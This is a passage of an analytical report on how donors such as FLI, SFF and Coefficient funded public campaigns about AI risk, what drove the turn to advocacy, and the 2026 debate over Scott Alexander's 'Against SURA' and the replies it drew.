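| Coefficient's commitments | $168M | $351M | $1,000M or more |
| The first as a percentage of the second | 2.6% | 3.1% | at most 1.6% |

On these assumptions, outside spending rose by half in 2026 but grew more slowly than Coefficient's. To keep pace, FLI would have had to spend almost $29 million on marketing, five times as much as the year before.

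The small rise in 2025 depends on leaving out three grants, totaling $2.5 million, that SFF's Initiative Committee made to advocacy and publicity in 2024. Including them raises the 2024 share to 4.1 percent, which means the share fell in 2025.

Election money matters even more. Supporters of regulation had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by early November 2026. If that counts as public pressure, the 2026 figure is about 6 percent, roughly twice the 2025 figure. Under this broad definition, outside work gained on inside work in 2026, but the money came mainly from AI company staff and other political donors, not FLI or SFF.

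### What came first

If FLI's fortune had caused the turn to the public, campaigns should have followed soon after the gift. They did not.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Buterin gives FLI half of his remaining meme coins |
| 2021 and 2022 | FLI announces research grants and moves most of the fortune to other organisations |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and FLI publishes the pause letter |
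| 2023 | Volunteers start PauseAI |
| 2024 | MIRI puts public communication ahead of research, and California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2025 | FLI publishes its statement against superintelligence |
| February 2026 | FLI launches its first multimillion-dollar advertising campaign |
| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns in public |

FLI published the pause letter 22 months after the gift and didn't buy advertising on a large scale until more than four and a half years after it. The letter's timing matches the progress of AI much more closely than it matches the gift. The letter appeared four months after ChatGPT and in the same month as GPT-4.

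But ChatGPT can explain only part of the change. Coefficient's staff saw the same technology and responded by paying for more research, so better AI explains why people wanted to do something but not why some of them chose to address the public. Disappointment with inside work is another part of the explanation. FLI cited the failure of voluntary commitments and the veto of SB 1047, and MIRI changed course because it had lost hope that its research would succeed in time. Neither organisation chose its new tactics because a donor asked for them.

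Public hostility to AI companies also grew over issues that safety donors had little to do with, such as jobs, children and data centres. Donors can pay for a coalition's meetings but can't easily create the grievances that bring people to them, so this hostility helps explain how FLI could recruit unions and churches in 2026.

New people brought attention that money could not buy. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Noah Smith (2026) described that week as the one when AI safety "hit the big time" in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Coxon's announcement had 170 million views on X, and a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agreed that AI could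 kill everyone, had 42 million.

FLI's two films about autonomous weapons together drew more than 75 million views over several years. A film view means more than a view on X, which counts one whenever a post appears on a screen. Still, Coxon's audience was enormous, and no grant paid for it. The resignation also came six days before FLI's assembly in Washington, so it is hard to credit FLI with the attention politicians gave to AI that month.

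The AI companies also raised alarm, and their chief executives can get news coverage for such warnings without paying for it. In October 2026, Alexander wrote that the companies' warnings had become much more dire and now included proposals to coordinate a slowdown.

Some critics say the money came first. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Parts of this are uncontroversial, since FLI announces its campaigns in press releases and states their aims. But intending to change public opinion doesn't show that it changed, and the dates above are hard to reconcile with a plan that began with money.

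After Coxon's resignation, Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, answered similar accusations in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston grants that many well-funded groups are trying to put AI risk in front of the public and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusations for their own reasons. Johnston has an interest here too, because OpenAI had subpoenaed The Midas Project. Even if both sides are right about each other's funding, that doesn't show what the funding achieved.

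### What would have happened without the funders

The answer differs a great deal from one tactic to another.

FLI would probably have published the pause letter without Buterin's gift. It had organised open letters about AI as early as 2015, when it was a small charity. A letter requires little more than a few staff, a website and a well-connected organiser. PauseAI published a statement similar to FLI's statement on superintelligence and attracted far fewer signatures. The Center for AI Safety, which had the contacts, gathered more than 1,000 signatures in a week for its letter against Anthropic. Reputation and contacts therefore matter more than money for open letters, although money may have helped FLI keep the staff who maintain those contacts.

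The gift mattered most for advertising. Before 2021, FLI never took in more than $3.3 million a year, so an $8 million campaign would have used up more than two years of its income. Few donors would have allowed that. FLI later had no need to ask them, and it recorded no fundraising activities in its 2025 accounts. Others had money for advertisements by the summer of 2026, but they spent it on candidates. Without FLI, advertising about AI risk would have come later and depended more on which elections were close.

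ControlAI combines spending on advertisements with cheap, persistent outreach. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, it first gets people's attention and then informs them, using advertisements to reach the public and cold emails to reach politicians. Some people in the field had warned ControlAI of the risks and advised it to talk about current issues instead. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 lawmakers backed its campaign for binding regulation.

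This is a high success rate, though lawmakers who answer a cold email about extinction are probably more sympathetic than average. Emails cost almost nothing, but ControlAI has to pay the staff who write them and attend the meetings. Tallinn is one of its backers, but the size of his gifts is unclear, so we can't tell whether ControlAI could have done this without him.

SFF's procedure and Tallinn's money had different effects on groups that lobby or campaign for particular laws. Tallinn could have funded the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Encode directly, without a grant round, and he already gives about $10 million a year more than SFF distributes. SFF's procedure added a chance for groups that only one evaluator liked. Without Tallinn's money, the lobbying groups would have had to find another large donor willing to pay for lobbying, and there were not many before 2026.

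Protest groups needed grants more to continue than to begin. PauseAI started with volunteers, and Elmore became a full-time organiser with gifts of $10,000 or less. Once a group has employees, a single refusal from a funder can endanger it. PauseAI US in 2024 and PauseAI in 2026 warned that their money would run out within months.

These warnings are the most direct evidence that a group's survival depended on grants, but they come from fundraising appeals, whose writers have an incentive to stress the danger. No large pause group has closed. Without FLI, PauseAI would have had about €292,000 over three years instead of €715,000. It would still have held marches, since marchers are unpaid, but it probably could not have employed a central team and also paid for the British group.

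A count of protests and organisations over time would be better evidence than any of these estimates. The available counts are patchy, such as PauseAI UK's figures for its own protests, and pictures can mislead. Transformer describes how AI-generated coverage of a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office illustrated it with a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs.

Even an accurate count would not show how protests affect the rest of the field. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more extreme groups change how people treat its moderate ones. This can help or hurt the moderates. A demand for a permanent ban may make mandatory testing look like a sensible compromise, or it may make officials wary of anyone who mentions extinction.

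The examples from AI are anecdotal and mixed. Saskia Bricmont's request for more public support suggests that pressure helps insiders, but PauseAI broke with PauseAI US because it feared that personal attacks would drive people away. If protest helps overall, a few hundred thousand dollars spent on it could increase the field's influence by far more than its share of spending suggests.

### Is there too little outside work or too much?

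Vael Gates and PauseAI think donors still underfund this kind of work. PauseAI argues that politicians need pressure from voters. It also expects that some shock will eventually make strong measures possible for a short time, and that only a movement that already exists can take advantage of it. If this is right, waiting until the public is alarmed is a mistake, because recruiting and training organisers takes time.

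Scott Alexander thinks many people concerned about AI have moved too far in the other direction. His essay *Against SURA* (October 2026) is about a set of beliefs he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. Its supporters, as he describes them, make three demands, all of which apply even if others keep racing:

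- AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop on their own.
- Employees who take it seriously must quit, including those who work on safety and those whose company is better than its rivals.
- Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own.

Alexander divides the possible strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. In Plan C, the companies that care most about safety build a lead, agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe before their rivals catch up. He prefers Plan A, but because he thinks it will probably fail, he sees much of humanity's chance in Plan C and thinks people should prepare for both.

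He thinks Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify a treaty, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people all quit, Plan C would be ruined and the race would go on without them. He also thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely.

Whether SURA helped depends on how much it raised the chance of a pause and how much it lowered the chance of survival without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving if it happens and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of survival is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 44 percent. Now suppose SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent but lowers the chance of survival without one from 40 to 30 percent. The overall chance falls to 37.5 percent, so in this example SURA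 was a mistake.

The result reverses if survival without a pause was only 5 percent likely to begin with. The overall chance of survival then starts at 12.5 percent, and the same rise in the chance of a pause and the same loss of a quarter bring it to about 15 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely alignment is to succeed during a race. Alexander allows that SURA could make sense for someone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C. Someone could also support SURA because they believe that racing is wrong whatever the consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help to bring about a pause.

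Mowshowitz agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best plan but will probably fail, so many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but not necessarily each person or group. He also doubts that the two plans conflict much in practice, because most of the disputed actions probably help both, and a moderate amount of SURA may even improve Plan C. Coxon's resignation supports part of this reply, since it drew more attention than any funded campaign had and meant the loss of only one researcher.

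Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, objects that Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that a company stop its work on more capable models, define the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and resume training if nobody follows. It would move its researchers to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. This keeps most of what Plan C needs. Irving also denies that a promise to pause if others do is easier to ask for, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do.

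Buterin also replied, although he had criticised FLI's political campaigns eight months earlier. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he argued against Alexander using Alexander's own earlier distinction between debate, which favours whoever is right, and weapons such as violence, which work equally well for everyone. Buterin counted racing to build powerful AI first as such a weapon, because any company or government can decide that it is the good side and needs the lead. He considered the plan functionally the same as openly nationalist calls for the United States to dominate AI, despite its gentler tone. He said he had only medium confidence in all of this.

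The weakness of his reply is that restraint by one side doesn't protect it if the others race anyway. Alexander, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), answered that he too wants a bargain that benefits everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree. Pace strongly dislikes Alexander's position but added that Alexander should not lose the argument just because so many people had written against him.

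Alexander had some support. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety precautions are expensive and only companies with a lead can afford them, so a pause by the leaders would let firms that take more risks get ahead. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes stopping now seem premature. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this did not affect its content. The argument works only if the leading companies would use their lead to improve safety, and researchers who resign have often stopped believing that they would.

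Little of this criticism applies to the campaigns FLI and SFF paid for. PauseAI wants a treaty and accepts that a pause by one company would not be a lasting solution, and FLI's advertisements ask for regulation. Both positions fit Alexander's Plan A. The letter against Anthropic comes closer to what he criticises, as does PauseAI US when it tells people at AI companies that their work is morally wrong.

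His claim that rationalists and effective altruists now agree on SURA is harder to judge. Irving's reply had 438 points on LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, so it was clearly popular there. But in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace 2026), which had 398 points, Katja Grace complains of the reverse. She wants to tell the public about the costs of unchecked AI, but keeps meeting people who worry about too much regulation or a halt that never ends. Some of them think the public is too powerful and unpredictable to rouse. The field's old caution seems to have persisted into late 2026.

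Alexander may be right about opinion on a few websites, and Gates about money. Herd and cousin_it (2026) say in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that both aims now receive substantial money and effort. That is true if "substantial" means millions, but the amounts are far from equal. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution for alignment research was almost three times the highest estimate of FLI and SFF's combined spending on outside work in 2025.
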